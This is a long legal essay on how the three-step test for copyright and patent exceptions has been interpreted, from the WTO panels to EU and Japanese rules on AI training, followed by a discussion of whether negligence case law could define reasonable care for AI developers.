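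The exception that passed the first condition probably cost owners more than the one that failed it. This was possible because the panel used "limited" to measure the loss of legal rights and left economic harm to the other two conditions.

The panel interpreted "normal exploitation" by combining what patent owners usually do with what patent law entitles them to do. It thought a short period without competitors after a patent expired was normal, because competitors barred from manufacturing would need time to build up stock. But it saw the extra period caused by regulatory approval as an accidental result of combining patent law with safety law. Most patented products need no such approval, so most owners never get that advantage.

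The two sides also disagreed about "legitimate interests". The EC argued that a patent owner's legitimate interest was the full enjoyment of its legal rights. The panel pointed out that every exception would then prejudice legitimate interests, since every exception takes away some legal right. It added that the reference to the legitimate interests of third parties would make no sense, because third parties have no legal right to use a patented invention.

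The panel instead read "legitimate" normatively, to mean interests that are "justifiable" because public policy or other social norms support them. As an example, it cited the many patent laws that let researchers experiment with a patented invention. These exceptions are often defended on the ground that patents are meant to spread technical knowledge. On that view, society and the researcher both have a legitimate interest in the experiment, even though the researcher has no legal right to conduct it over the owner's objection until the law grants an exception.

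This reading makes the phrase workable, but it also gives panels wide discretion, because they must decide which policies and norms count. The TRIPS negotiators considered an illustrative list that included private and scientific use. They dropped it, as their predecessors had dropped the list in Stockholm, and left no explanation in the records.

The panel allowed regulatory review and refused stockpiling, according to UNCTAD's *Canada-Patent Protection of Pharmaceutical Products*. WTO members adopted the panel's report on 7 April 2000. According to *Canada* (2017), the published arbitration award on implementing the ruling, Canada announced on 25 April that it would carry out the recommendations.

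### "Certain special cases": radios in bars and shops

In the copyright case, the WTO's *United States* (2000), the EC challenged two exemptions in section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act, which let businesses play radio and television broadcasts to customers without paying the owners of the music.

The older "homestyle" exemption, from 1976, covered businesses that used a single receiver "of a kind commonly used in private homes". Congress based it largely on a Supreme Court case about George Aiken's 1,055-square-foot fast-food restaurant, which played a radio through four ceiling speakers.

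Congress added a much wider "business" exemption in 1998. Bars and restaurants under 3,750 square feet, and shops under 2,000, could play broadcast music on any equipment. Larger businesses also qualified if they stayed within limits such as six loudspeakers in total and four in any one room. The homestyle exemption then mattered little for music, because both governments agreed that it now covered only broadcasts of dramatic works such as operas and musicals.

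The panel treated the three conditions as cumulative, so an exemption that failed any one of them was unlawful. Because both governments had agreed on this, nobody argued for the more flexible reading that some scholars later preferred. The panel also insisted that each condition have its own meaning.

The panel began with dictionary definitions. It read "certain" to mean that an exception must be clearly defined, though legislators need not identify every situation it might cover. It read "special" to mean that the exception must also be narrow, in both quantity and quality. The EC wanted the panel to require a legitimate public policy purpose as well, but the panel refused to judge whether a country's reasons were good. It would consider a law's stated purpose only as evidence of how wide or clear the exception was.

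Everyone agreed that the business exemption was clearly defined, since it could be applied by measuring a business's floor area. The dispute was about how broad it was, and the panel relied on estimates of how many businesses each exemption could cover.

| Type of business | Small enough for homestyle exemption | Small enough for business exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 16% | 70% |
| Bars | 13.5% | 73% |
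| Shops | 18% | 45% |

*Estimated shares of US establishments, from studies of 1995 (homestyle) and 1999 (business). The business figures leave out larger premises that qualified through their equipment.*

The United States argued that many of these businesses played no music or played CDs, which neither exemption covered. The panel counted them anyway, because any of them could start playing the radio once that was free. It also noted that governments had created the relevant right in 1948 with places like restaurants and shops in mind. An exemption covering most restaurants and bars and nearly half of shops could hardly be a special case.

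The homestyle exemption passed, even though its wording was rather vague and the equipment that people keep at home changes over time. American judges had considered at least eight factors when they applied it, including floor area, the number of speakers and whether the speakers were built into the ceiling. But the panel found that judges had generally applied the exemption consistently since 1976, and this case law made it clear enough to count as "certain". The business exemption was too broad despite its precise numbers.

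The panel did not say how large a share of businesses a country could exempt. Its rulings do not even establish that the limit for shops lies somewhere between 18% and 45%, because the panel looked at bars, restaurants and shops together and also relied on the fact that the homestyle exemption now covered very little music. A government planning to exempt 30% of its shops would still have had to guess whether that was allowed.

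### The circularity in "normal exploitation"

The panel could have stopped there for the business exemption, but it also examined the other two conditions. "Normal exploitation" was the harder of the two to define, because the obvious definitions are circular.

Copyright owners exploit a work by charging people to use it. If "normal" exploitation included every use for which they could charge, every exception would conflict with it and fail the test, because anyone who relies on an exception, such as a teacher who copies a page without paying, deprives the owner of a possible fee.

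If "normal" included only the uses for which owners already charge, a government could protect almost any exception by enacting it. Nobody sells licences for a use that the law has made free, so after a few years the government could cite the lack of licences as proof that charging was never normal.

The EC wanted something close to the broad definition, covering at least every use that brings the user an economic benefit. The United States asked instead which markets an owner would ordinarily expect to exploit. It pointed out that collecting societies, which sell licences on behalf of songwriters and publishers, had licensed only about 10.5% to 19% of restaurants, although about 74% played music.

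The WTO panel tried to avoid both problems by accepting the American question as a way to find out what was usual, while adding a normative element to "normal", as the patent panel had done. For that element it relied on the study group that had prepared the Stockholm conference. The group wanted to reserve for authors all uses that had, or were likely to acquire, "considerable economic or practical importance". The panel therefore considered likely future markets as well as existing ones. It decided that an exception conflicts with normal exploitation if the free uses compete with the ways owners normally make money from a right and deprive them of "significant or tangible commercial gains".

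A use that would bring in only trivial sums does not count as normal exploitation of a work, so some exceptions can survive. A government also cannot rely on the absence of licences if its own law, or the cost of enforcing the right, explains why there are none.

The panel applied the same reasoning to a private agreement. In 1995 the collecting societies had agreed with the NLBA, a trade association, to exempt its members' premises below 3,500 square feet, which was close to what Congress later enacted. The United States treated this as evidence that copyright owners did not expect to be paid. The panel replied that owners who choose to give up fees can later change their minds, but a statute removes that choice. Members also still had to pay $30 a year for the "exemption licence". Courts face a related problem when they use industry custom to decide what care is reasonable.

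The business exemption failed again under this approach. It closed off a major potential source of royalties and encouraged businesses to switch from CDs to the radio, which could lower the price of licences for CDs.

The panel only partly avoided the circularity. Its definition of a conflict with "normal exploitation" still depends on how owners "normally" make money, and the panel didn't specify how large a "significant" gain must be. Considering likely markets also brings back some of the first problem. If a new payment system made it cheap to charge cafés a cent for every song, a use once too trivial to matter might become a market worth protecting. The panel limited this effect by considering only current conditions and the near future, but exceptions could still shrink whenever charging became easier.

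The panel made the condition stricter by judging each exclusive right separately. The United States calculated that the business exemption could affect at most 2.7% to 4.3% of the revenue of ASCAP, one of the main American collecting societies. But the panel held that income from one right, such as broadcasting, could not make up for a conflict with another, such as playing broadcasts in public places, so a small effect on a song's total earnings did not rule out a conflict.

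The panel's treatment of the homestyle exemption shows how hard it is to avoid this circularity. The panel found no conflict because nobody had shown that copyright owners licensed broadcasts of operas or musicals to bars and shops. Yet the exemption had been law since 1976, and the panel itself had warned that a lack of licences proves little when the law makes a use free. Its conclusion is still plausible, but it depends on a judgment about the market that the definition did not supply. The panel had seen no evidence of such licensing in other countries either, and few bars seem likely to rely on broadcast opera to attract customers.

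### "Unreasonably prejudice" and what followed

On the last condition, the panel accepted that every exception does some harm, so the issue was how much harm is unreasonable. It held that prejudice becomes unreasonable if an exception causes or could cause "an unreasonable loss of income". This makes clear that potential losses count and that lost income is a suitable measure, but it repeats the word "unreasonable" without defining how much loss is too much.

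The United States put the annual loss to EC right holders at about $416,000 to $708,000, starting from the royalties that the two largest collecting societies had paid out. The EC put the annual loss to right holders of all nationalities at $53.65 million. It counted the businesses within the size limits, reduced the number to those likely to play the radio, and assumed that all of them would otherwise pay the fee.

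Some of the gap arises because the figures cover different groups of people. But even if EC right holders were due only 5% of the larger figure, near the bottom of the American estimates of their share, they would lose about $2.7 million, nearly four times the highest American total. Most of the remaining gap comes from the old disagreement about whether to count the licences that owners had sold or those they could have sold.

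The panel thought both estimates had some value and did not choose between them. It didn't need to, because the United States had to prove that its exemption met all three conditions and had not shown that the prejudice was reasonable, so the business exemption failed the third condition too. The homestyle exemption passed because small premises with domestic equipment had never been a significant source of royalties, and the EC had not shown that they were likely to become one.

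The panel decided the case on the burden of proof, so it did not have to draw a line between reasonable and unreasonable losses. That was a sensible way to settle the dispute, but it left other governments unsure how much lost income was acceptable, even though they now knew they would need good evidence about it.

The panel recommended that the United States bring the business exemption into line with TRIPS, but Congress did not do so. In November 2001 WTO arbitrators set the EC's loss at €1,219,900 a year, or about $1.1 million at the time, which was much closer to the American estimates than to the European one. The United States later paid $3.3 million to cover three years. The exemption was still in the statute more than two decades after the ruling, so a 3,000-square-foot bar could play the radio to its customers without paying for the music.

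## How the test was read after 2000

The WTO panels compared whole statutes with a treaty in disputes between governments. European judges soon began applying the same words to individual acts of copying, under Article 5(5) of the 2001 EU directive. The test, which diplomats had written for legislators, could now determine whether a person was entitled to copy a film.

### A film, a press review and an illegal download

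In the best-known French case, the producers' copy protection stopped a man from copying his DVD of David Lynch's *Mulholland Drive* to VHS tape to watch at his mother's house. French law had an exception for private copying, and the Paris Court of Appeal held that his copy would not encroach on the film's normal exploitation on DVD. France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, reversed that decision in February 2006. According to Senftleben's *The International Three-Step Test* (2010), the court reasoned that digital copying had increased the risk of piracy and that DVD sales were important for recovering the cost of making films.

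Neither reason has much to do with one tape in a parent's home. The Court of Cassation in effect considered what would happen if everyone could copy DVDs, while the appeal court had considered this copy. The WTO copyright panel had also looked at everyone who could use an exemption, which gives the Court of Cassation's approach some support. But the panel had figures for the number of businesses and the royalties at stake, whereas the Court of Cassation relied on general propositions about piracy and film finance.

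Courts in different countries also disagreed about digital press reviews. Dutch ministries scanned newspaper articles and circulated them to staff by email and intranet, with some search and archive functions. Dutch law had a long-standing exception for press reviews, and the parties disputed its details. In March 2005 the District Court of The Hague declined to resolve that dispute because it thought the practice failed the three-step test anyway. Publishers were starting to sell articles digitally, and the court held that the ministries' reviews would "endanger" that market.

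The Swiss Federal Supreme Court was more permissive in June 2007. It allowed commercial media-monitoring services to copy press articles for business customers, and found that an exception guaranteeing payment to right holders did not breach the three-step test. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar approach to payment in 1999, when it let a technical library in Hanover keep sending out copies of journal articles but held that authors were entitled to payment, even though the statute did not expressly provide for it.

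The facts partly explain the different results, since a searchable archive is closer to something a publisher might sell. The results also depend on which condition a court thinks is at stake. Once the Dutch court had found a conflict with normal exploitation, payment could not have made the ministries' copying lawful, because on the Stockholm reading payment can only make a prejudice reasonable. The Swiss court treated the same sort of copying as something right holders could reasonably be paid to tolerate. A company planning a digital press review in 2008 would have had to guess which view its courts would take.

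In June 2008 the District Court of The Hague used the test to narrow another exception. The Dutch private copying provision did not distinguish between legal and illegal sources, and its drafting history showed that the legislature meant to allow copying from both. The court held in a single sentence that copying from an illegal source conflicted with the test.

Senftleben argues that the EU combined a closed list of exceptions with an open test in the worst possible way. People cannot rely on the wording of the precise exceptions if a court may then apply three vague conditions, so the list does not give them the certainty it should. Courts also cannot use the test to respond to new technology, because Article 5(5) only lets them narrow the listed exceptions. American fair use may even be more predictable, because the statute lists the factors that a court will consider. Senftleben's evidence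 is a handful of cases, though, and he acknowledges that other Dutch courts cited the test only to support results they had already reached under domestic rules.

German judges found a way around this rigidity when photographers and artists objected to the thumbnails in Google's image search. The Federal Court of Justice held that the right of quotation did not cover thumbnails, but that copyright owners who put pictures online without blocking search engines had implicitly agreed to the use of thumbnails. Senftleben doubts that such owners intend to agree to this.

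None of the rulings on the three-step test gives users limits as exact as those courts can set when they interpret a narrower provision. Under the right of quotation, for example, a Dutch court in Alkmaar allowed a search engine for rented housing to show descriptions of up to 155 characters, the address and rent, and one picture no larger than 194 by 145 pixels.

### When the EU's highest court relied on the test

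The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives national courts binding interpretations of EU law, could have made the conditions more uniform, but its early decisions did little to interpret them. In *Infopaq* (2009), a Danish media-monitoring company scanned newspapers, converted the scans to text and printed each search term with the five words on either side of it. The Court held that copyright could protect such an 11-word extract. It also held that the exception for temporary copies did not cover the printouts, because they lasted until someone chose to throw them away. The Court mentioned Article 5(5) as a reason to interpret exceptions strictly, but the printouts would have fallen outside the exception without it.

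In a second *Infopaq* ruling in 2012, the Court went further and held that temporary copies that meet all the detailed conditions of their own exception must also be taken to satisfy Article 5(5). A company relying on that exception therefore did not have to check the three phrases separately.

The test mattered much more in *ACI Adam* (2014), which grew out of the Hague dispute over illegal sources. Dutch importers and manufacturers of blank discs had to pay a levy to compensate authors for private copying, and they objected that it also covered copies from illegal sources. The directive's private copying exception does not mention the source, so the Court could not settle the point from its wording alone.

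The Court held that the exception does not cover copies made from illegal sources. It reasoned that allowing them would encourage the circulation of pirated works and inevitably reduce lawful sales, which would conflict with normal exploitation. It would also unreasonably prejudice copyright holders by forcing them to tolerate piracy. The Court's strict approach to exceptions also supported this result, but the three-step test supplied much of the reasoning and helped overturn a policy that the Dutch legislature had deliberately chosen. The Court gave no figures for the lost sales, and calling them inevitable was a strong claim, since some people who download a film illegally would never have paid for it.

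In *Filmspeler* (2017), a Dutch trader sold media players with software that linked to illegal streaming sites. The Court held that the exception for temporary copies did not cover the copies a player makes during streaming, because buyers deliberately used unauthorised streams and this would usually reduce lawful transactions. The Court relied partly on Article 5(5), but considered it together with the exception's own conditions, so it is hard to tell whether the copies would have failed those conditions anyway.

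After these two judgments, it is fairly predictable that copying from an obviously illegal source will fail the three-step test. In other cases, EU judges and their advisers can still decide a dispute without the test. In 2025 Advocate General Emiliou, one of the Court's independent advisers, gave an opinion in a long-running dispute about music sampling. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Every breath you take is intertextual* (2025) notes that the opinion did not mention the test.

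### The Max Planck declaration and its critics

Some scholars thought the problem was how courts and panels applied the conditions. In 2008 a group led from the Max Planck Institute in Munich published a declaration calling for a "balanced interpretation" of the test. They wanted courts to assess the three conditions together as a whole, instead of letting any single condition decide the matter. They also rejected the idea that the test requires exceptions to be interpreted narrowly.

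Suppose a publisher sells large-print textbooks for €60, and a country lets charities make their own large-print copies for students with poor sight if they pay the publisher €5 per copy. Under the WTO panel's approach, if the charities' copies compete with the publisher's sales and deprive it of significant income, they conflict with normal exploitation, and the exception fails without the court considering the payment or the students' needs. Under the declaration's approach, the court would weigh both against the lost sales. The declaration even proposes that an exception does not conflict with normal exploitation if it rests on important competing considerations.

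The declaration's signatories also asked courts to respect third-party interests, including fundamental rights, competition and scientific progress, although only the patent version of the test in TRIPS mentions third parties. They distinguished authors from the companies that later acquire their rights, since authors may benefit more from a direct payment than from an exclusive right held by a publisher.

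Kur (2009), in *Of Oceans, Islands, and Inland Water*, likewise argued that the WTO panels had given too little weight to the test's flexibility. Kur accepts that a person who relies on an exception normally has to plead it and prove the facts behind it, but says this rule exists for procedural convenience and does not imply that exceptions rank below the rights they limit. The distinction is useful because courts that require the user to prove an exception can easily end up reading it narrowly too.

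Defenders of the cumulative reading, including the French scholar André Lucas and the former WIPO official Mihály Ficsor, answered that the declaration departs from the treaty. The treaty joins the conditions with "and", and the Stockholm committee had treated a conflict with normal exploitation as enough to rule out an exception. An overall assessment could let a government take over an author's main market if it had good enough reasons. These defenders also pointed out that words such as "normal" and "unreasonably" already leave room for public policy, so courts can be flexible within each condition.

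The critics have the better case on the text and the drafting history. Their argument from flexibility is also fair, but it makes the cumulative reading less certain than it seems, because a judge who reads public policy into the word "normal" is making much the same assessment as the declaration proposed. The CJEU did not adopt the declaration's approach in *ACI Adam* or *Filmspeler*, but it has also held that courts must interpret exceptions so that they remain effective, which slightly supports the scholars' second point.

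The cumulative approach remains in use. For example, the IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) considers the conditions in order and cites the WTO copyright panel as authority for doing so.

### Japan's borrowed phrase

Japan put one phrase from the test into its copyright law and let officials explain it. Article 30-4 of the Japanese Copyright Act, in force since January 2019, lets anyone use a work as far as necessary if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Reading a novel for pleasure counts as enjoying it, but extracting word statistics from a million novels does not. The article lists data analysis as an example of a permitted use and does not exclude commercial use.

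The permission does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the nature and purpose of the work and the circumstances of its use. This wording comes from the last condition of the three-step test but omits the word "legitimate". Japanese legislators therefore made the first question, about purpose, fairly definite and left most of the uncertainty in this proviso.

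For several years the proviso had one standard example: if someone sells a database designed for data analysis, a company may not copy it for that purpose without paying. The example was sensible but did not help an illustrator whose pictures were on the open web. After image generators became popular in 2022, the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which administers copyright law, had an expert subcommittee prepare more detailed guidance. The agency received nearly 25,000 comments during the public consultation and published the guidance in March 2024.

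The agency asks whether a use conflicts with the market for the work or obstructs its potential future sales channels. The WTO copyright panel had interpreted "normal exploitation" similarly. In Japan, then, "unreasonably prejudice" covers matters that the treaty divides between two conditions.

The guidance settled several practical points, at least as far as the agency could settle them:

- An owner's objection to AI training does not by itself make the training unreasonable.
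- Competition from AI output that shares only a style with earlier works does not count as unreasonable prejudice, because copyright does not protect style.
- A developer that fine-tunes a model in order to reproduce the creative expression in particular works has a purpose of enjoyment, and so cannot use Article 30-4 in the first place.
- Bypassing a technical block to copy material may fall within the proviso if the circumstances suggest that the owner will sell it as a database for analysis.

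A newspaper might sell access to its archive for data analysis and use a robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated web crawlers, to keep AI companies out. A developer that ignores the file and copies the articles is at serious risk of losing the exception because the copying would damage the newspaper's market. A blogger who sells no data and blocks no crawlers, but objects by adding "no AI training" to each page, gets much less protection because the blogger has no such market.

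This is much more specific than the phrase in the statute, and a developer's engineers could build some of it into a crawler. But developers must still predict whether an owner is likely to sell a database later. The agency did not say how strong the evidence of a future sale must be, or how large a loss counts as unreasonable. It told developers not to knowingly collect data from pirate sites, and warned that doing so would make them more likely to be held responsible if their models later produced infringing output. It did not hold that training on pirated copies is always unlawful.

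Style also remains difficult in practice, although the agency's distinction is clear in principle. A model fine-tuned on 50 pictures by one illustrator may learn only the illustrator's manner of drawing, or it may reproduce recognisable parts of the pictures. The developer may not know which has happened until users start generating images.

The agency described its guidance as non-binding, and by the end of 2025 no Japanese court was known to have ruled on how the proviso applies to AI training. The Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi newspapers had sued the AI search company Perplexity that August, but mainly over its collection of articles to answer users' questions. A court could decide those claims without interpreting "unreasonably prejudice" if it found that the company intended users to enjoy the articles' expression. Developers therefore had reasonably clear official advice but did not know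 whether judges would follow it.

### AI training in the EU

The EU has a more conventional exception in a 2019 directive. Article 4 permits copying for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text and data to find information such as patterns and correlations. The user must have lawful access to the material, and right holders can opt out, for example by machine-readable means if the material is online. Article 7(2) applies the three-step test to this exception. Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* calls this provision the "backdoor" through which TDM exceptions might be declared inapplicable to generative AI.

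The EU AI Act relies on the 2019 directive for its copyright duties, and Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called this "inadequate" in a draft report in June 2025.

The exception is easy to challenge because developers copy huge amounts of almost every kind of material, which hardly looks like a "special case", and the resulting models may produce text and images that people use instead of the originals. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* treats such substitution as relevant to normal exploitation and compliance with the test, but not as a formal criterion for infringement. The IPKat argues that no single exception could cover all AI training and still satisfy the three conditions.

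Supporters can reply that training extracts patterns from works and that the opt-out protects owners who want to sell licences. The earlier circularity recurs here. Some publishers now license their archives for training, partly because the law lets them withhold permission. Critics can cite those licences as proof of a normal market that free training would damage, while supporters can cite them as proof that the exception leaves the market intact.

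The outcome of the test also depends on whether harm caused by a model's output counts against the earlier copying for training. The Hamburg Regional Court addressed this in September 2024, in a case the photographer Robert Kneschke brought against LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while compiling a dataset of almost six billion image links and descriptions. The court rejected his claim under a separate exception for scientific research, but also discussed the general TDM exception. It saw no breach of the three-step test in copying a picture to check whether its description matched. AI images might one day compete with photographers' work, but the court thought that relying on technical developments nobody could yet foresee in detail would make it impossible to draw a clear legal line.

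The WTO panel had been willing to consider likely future markets, so the Hamburg court was probably less demanding of users on this point than the panel. The court's remarks also concern making a dataset, which differs considerably from training a commercial model on it.

The CJEU received its first generative AI case in April 2025, when a Budapest court referred *Like Company v Google*. Like Company runs Hungarian web portals and alleges that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Two of the four questions concern training. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), a study that Google funded, reports that Google relied on the TDM exception and the exception for temporary copies. Under the second *Infopaq* ruling, no separate argument about the three-step test would be needed if the exception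 for temporary copies applied.

The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, urged the Court to be cautious and called the reference "factually murky". Advocate General Szpunar seems to have shared some of that concern. On 3 November 2026 he advised the Court to declare the training questions inadmissible (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the publishers' right covers the "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training.

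Szpunar nevertheless answered the questions for completeness. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he works through the three conditions and concludes that the test "does not call for a different interpretation" of the TDM exception, which generally permits training. He warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that developers still may not take material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. Szpunar's view and The IPKat's are therefore closer than they first appear, because both leave some training outside the exception.

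Szpunar saw more difficulty in the chatbot's answers. An answer that only reports facts from an article is allowed, but one that recognisably reuses the article's expression, so that the reader no longer needs the original, may infringe the publisher's right. He deals with at least some of the harm from substitution when the answer appears, so there is less reason to prohibit the earlier training because of that harm.

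The Court is not bound by his opinion but usually follows such advice. AFP's *IA* (2026) reported that a judgment was expected within about six months. If the judges follow him on admissibility, they may decide the case without addressing training or the three-step test. National courts would then have a carefully reasoned opinion to cite but no binding answer on those issues.

### What became of each phrase

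| Phrase | More specific since 2000? | More predictable since 2000? |
|---|---|---|
| "Certain special cases" | Hardly | No, for broad new uses such as AI training |
| "Normal exploitation" | Yes, for illegal sources | Yes, for illegal sources; otherwise little |
| "Unreasonably prejudice" | Yes, in Japan's guidance | Partly in Japan, if courts follow the guidance |
| "Legitimate interests" | No | No |

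The WTO panel gave "certain special cases" most of its meaning. Later European courts had little reason to develop the phrase because the directive already listed the permitted exceptions. AI training now reopens the question of what counts as a special case, since the text and data mining exception has a definite purpose but applies to an enormous quantity of material, and the earlier cases provide no basis for deriving a maximum.

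Courts have decided more disputes on "normal exploitation" than on any other phrase in the test, and they still disagree about what it means. The Paris courts gave opposite answers about the same DVD. The clear exception is the rule on illegal sources, which is fairly specific and is binding in the EU. It is less obvious that the rule is correct, because the CJEU assumed the effect on sales.

Officials gave "unreasonably prejudice" its most detailed meaning where they wrote down examples. In Europe, payment often makes a prejudice easier to justify, but courts have not said how much lost income is too much. A Japanese developer can look up the agency's views on robots.txt files and databases, but those views don't establish how a judge would rule.

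The reading of "legitimate interests" has changed least. The Max Planck group wanted courts to consider the interests of users and competitors, but European judges have mostly continued to discuss copyright owners' lost sales, and Japan left out the word "legitimate".

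## Deciding case by case

Courts have been interpreting "reasonable care" for much longer than they have the three-step test, mostly in negligence cases, where an injured person sues for compensation. Negligence law already applies to AI companies, so judges could partly settle what the phrase means for frontier AI even if Congress passes no new law.

### What a negligence case decides

As Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), the plaintiff (the person who sues) has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it. The breach must also have caused a kind of injury that the law recognises. The plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

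Suppose a developer releases a model with weak safeguards, and a criminal uses it to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers. This delays a patient's surgery, causing lasting harm. The court would first ask whether the developer had a duty to protect strangers like the patient from criminals who misuse its model. It would then ask about breach, meaning whether a reasonable developer would have tested the safeguards more or made them stronger.

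The patient must also show that the attack would have failed if the developer had been careful. That could be difficult if the criminal might have used another company's model instead. Even if the patient shows this, the claim fails if the harm was too remote or unforeseeable. The patient's physical injury would count, but a pharmacy next door that only lost customers would probably get nothing, because courts often reject claims for purely financial loss.

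A ruling on duty affects a whole category of claims. If a court holds that developers owe no duty to the victims of other people's crimes, later victims in that court's jurisdiction never get to argue about safeguards. If the court finds a duty, claims can go forward, but engineers still don't know which safeguards they need. They would learn that only from a decision on breach, which in American courts the jury usually makes. The judge decides breach only if the evidence allows just one reasonable answer.

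Jurors normally announce a result without giving reasons. Suppose they find a developer negligent after hearing that it tested a model for nine days and ignored an employee's warning. Other developers can't tell whether 14 days of testing would have been enough, or whether the jurors cared more about the warning. Another jury could hear the same evidence and reach the opposite verdict, because the first verdict binds only the parties.

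Trial judges sometimes write opinions, but these do not bind courts in later cases either. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) adds that trial judges rarely explain the facts and the law fully. Authoritative statements of the law come from appeals, and only a tiny minority of disputes are appealed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before judgment. A settlement produces no ruling, and the parties often keep its terms secret.

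### Holmes and the railway crossing

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, thought that repeated cases should turn the vague standard of reasonable care into specific rules. In *The Common Law* (1881), he argued that a judge who has seen many similar accidents learns what prudent people do in that situation. The judge should then state the required precaution as a rule, instead of leaving the question to each new jury.

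Collisions at railway crossings were a good test of the theory because they were common and much alike. In *Railroad Company v. Houston* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court had already held that a traveller must look and listen before crossing the tracks. By 1906, when the Arkansas Supreme Court decided *Scott v. St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Company*, failing to do so generally counted as negligence in that state. The court still left the question of negligence to a jury if an ordinarily prudent person might not have expected a train at that moment.

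Holmes went further in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). Nathan Goodman approached a crossing in his truck at 10 or 12 miles an hour and slowed to 5 or 6 about 40 feet away. According to his widow, a railway building blocked his view up the line until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. A train travelling at 60 miles an hour or more killed him. A jury found for his widow, and an appeal court upheld the verdict.

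The Supreme Court reversed it. Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near "must stop and get out of his vehicle", though this would not often be necessary. He accepted that juries generally decide what due care requires, but thought judges should settle the matter "once for all" where the required conduct is clear.

The rule lasted less than seven years. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, came to a crossing where parked boxcars hid the main track. He stopped, looked as far as he could and listened. He heard no bell or whistle, so he drove on, and a passenger train hit his truck. The lower courts relied on *Goodman* and ruled against him without letting the jury decide.

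In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for a jury to consider. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that drivers rarely get out to inspect a railway line, and that doing so may be useless or dangerous. A train at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so it could arrive just as the driver gets back behind the wheel. If Pokora had left his truck beside the boxcars, a locomotive might have pushed them into it. If he had parked at the kerb, what he saw on foot would have been out of date by the time he drove across.

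Holmes's rule was specific and bound the federal courts, but it could require the wrong conduct. Cardozo also called it a source of confusion and noted that state courts had given it only wavering support, so it had not made the law very predictable.

*Pokora* only partly refutes Holmes's theory. Cardozo thought *Goodman* was rightly decided, because Goodman had 18 feet of clear space in which he could have seen the train and had failed to look. Courts could still lay down a rule when breaking it would be so plainly careless that no reasonable person would disagree. The duty to look had grown out of what careful travellers ordinarily did, whereas the duty to get out came from a judge's reasoning about one accident. Cardozo thought courts should be especially cautious about rules with "no background of experience" behind them.

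After half a century of railroad crossing cases, courts still disagreed about whether drivers always had to stop. Pennsylvania's courts required it at every crossing, while most others said it depended on the circumstances.

Courts have even less experience to draw on in AI cases. A judge might hold, after one accident, that a developer unsure about a model's dangerous capabilities must pay for 30 days of outside testing. That rule might make sense for a new model trained at far greater scale, but it would be excessive for a minor update, and harmful if the update closed a security hole that criminals were already using.

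### Do appeal courts converge?

Holmes's theory concerns what happens over many cases. Niblett and colleagues looked for signs that the law had settled in this way in 461 American state appellate decisions from 1970 to 2005 on construction disputes involving the economic loss rule. This rule generally prevents people from recovering purely financial losses through negligence or similar claims. If a builder installs windows badly and they let in rain, the owner cannot sue in negligence for the cost of refitting them, though a contract claim may be possible. If the rain ruins the owner's furniture, a negligence claim for that damage can go ahead.

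Courts applied exceptions to the rule in 171 of the decisions. The researchers classed 114 of these as generally recognised exceptions, such as the one for damaged furniture. The other 57 were idiosyncratic, meaning that courts elsewhere had rejected them. For example, Colorado courts held that builders owed homeowners a separate duty of care, while Utah courts refused to recognise one in similar cases.

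For about 25 years the law seemed to be settling. The share of decisions that relied on idiosyncratic exceptions fell to about 10% by the mid-1990s, then rose again. The researchers admit they would have reported convergence if they had written the paper ten years earlier. They found no change in the building industry that explained the reversal. Plaintiffs had started bringing different claims, but that explained only part of the increase in generally recognised exceptions. Idiosyncratic exceptions increased because courts adopted ones that other courts had already considered and refused.

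The states also differed. New York courts applied an exception in 16% of their 44 cases, while California courts did so in 53% of 34. Over time, exceptions became less common in California and more common in Florida. The researchers found that none of the explanations they tested, which were regional growth, methods of choosing judges and judges' politics, accounted for the differences between states.

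Experience helped somewhat. States with more cases used idiosyncratic exceptions less often, and a state's first ten decisions were more likely to include them than its later ones. But courts in states with at least ten cases kept adding exceptions, and they produced 76% of the idiosyncratic decisions after 1997.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that judges will agree once they have heard enough cases. It is weaker evidence that the law is unpredictable, because courts followed the rule and its generally recognised exceptions about 88% of the time, and the law may have been settled within particular states. The study also concerns a disputed boundary between contract and negligence law, where judges disagree about fairness as well as efficiency. It doesn't directly test whether juries and judges come to agree on what precautions are reasonable.

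Richard Posner, one of the study's authors, was known for the theory that judge-made law tends toward efficient rules. *The Evolution of Precedent*, a theoretical working paper, tests that theory with a model in which appellate judges have personal biases and are reluctant to change precedent. In the model, the law reaches efficient rules only in very special circumstances, but it improves on average under more plausible ones. Judges could therefore improve AI safety law over time without ever giving developers a stable set of requirements. Construction technology barely changed over the 35 years of the study, whereas today's AI models might be obsolete by the time an appeal court hears a case about them.

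### Weighing a precaution

Judges do have a general method for deciding which precautions are reasonable. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

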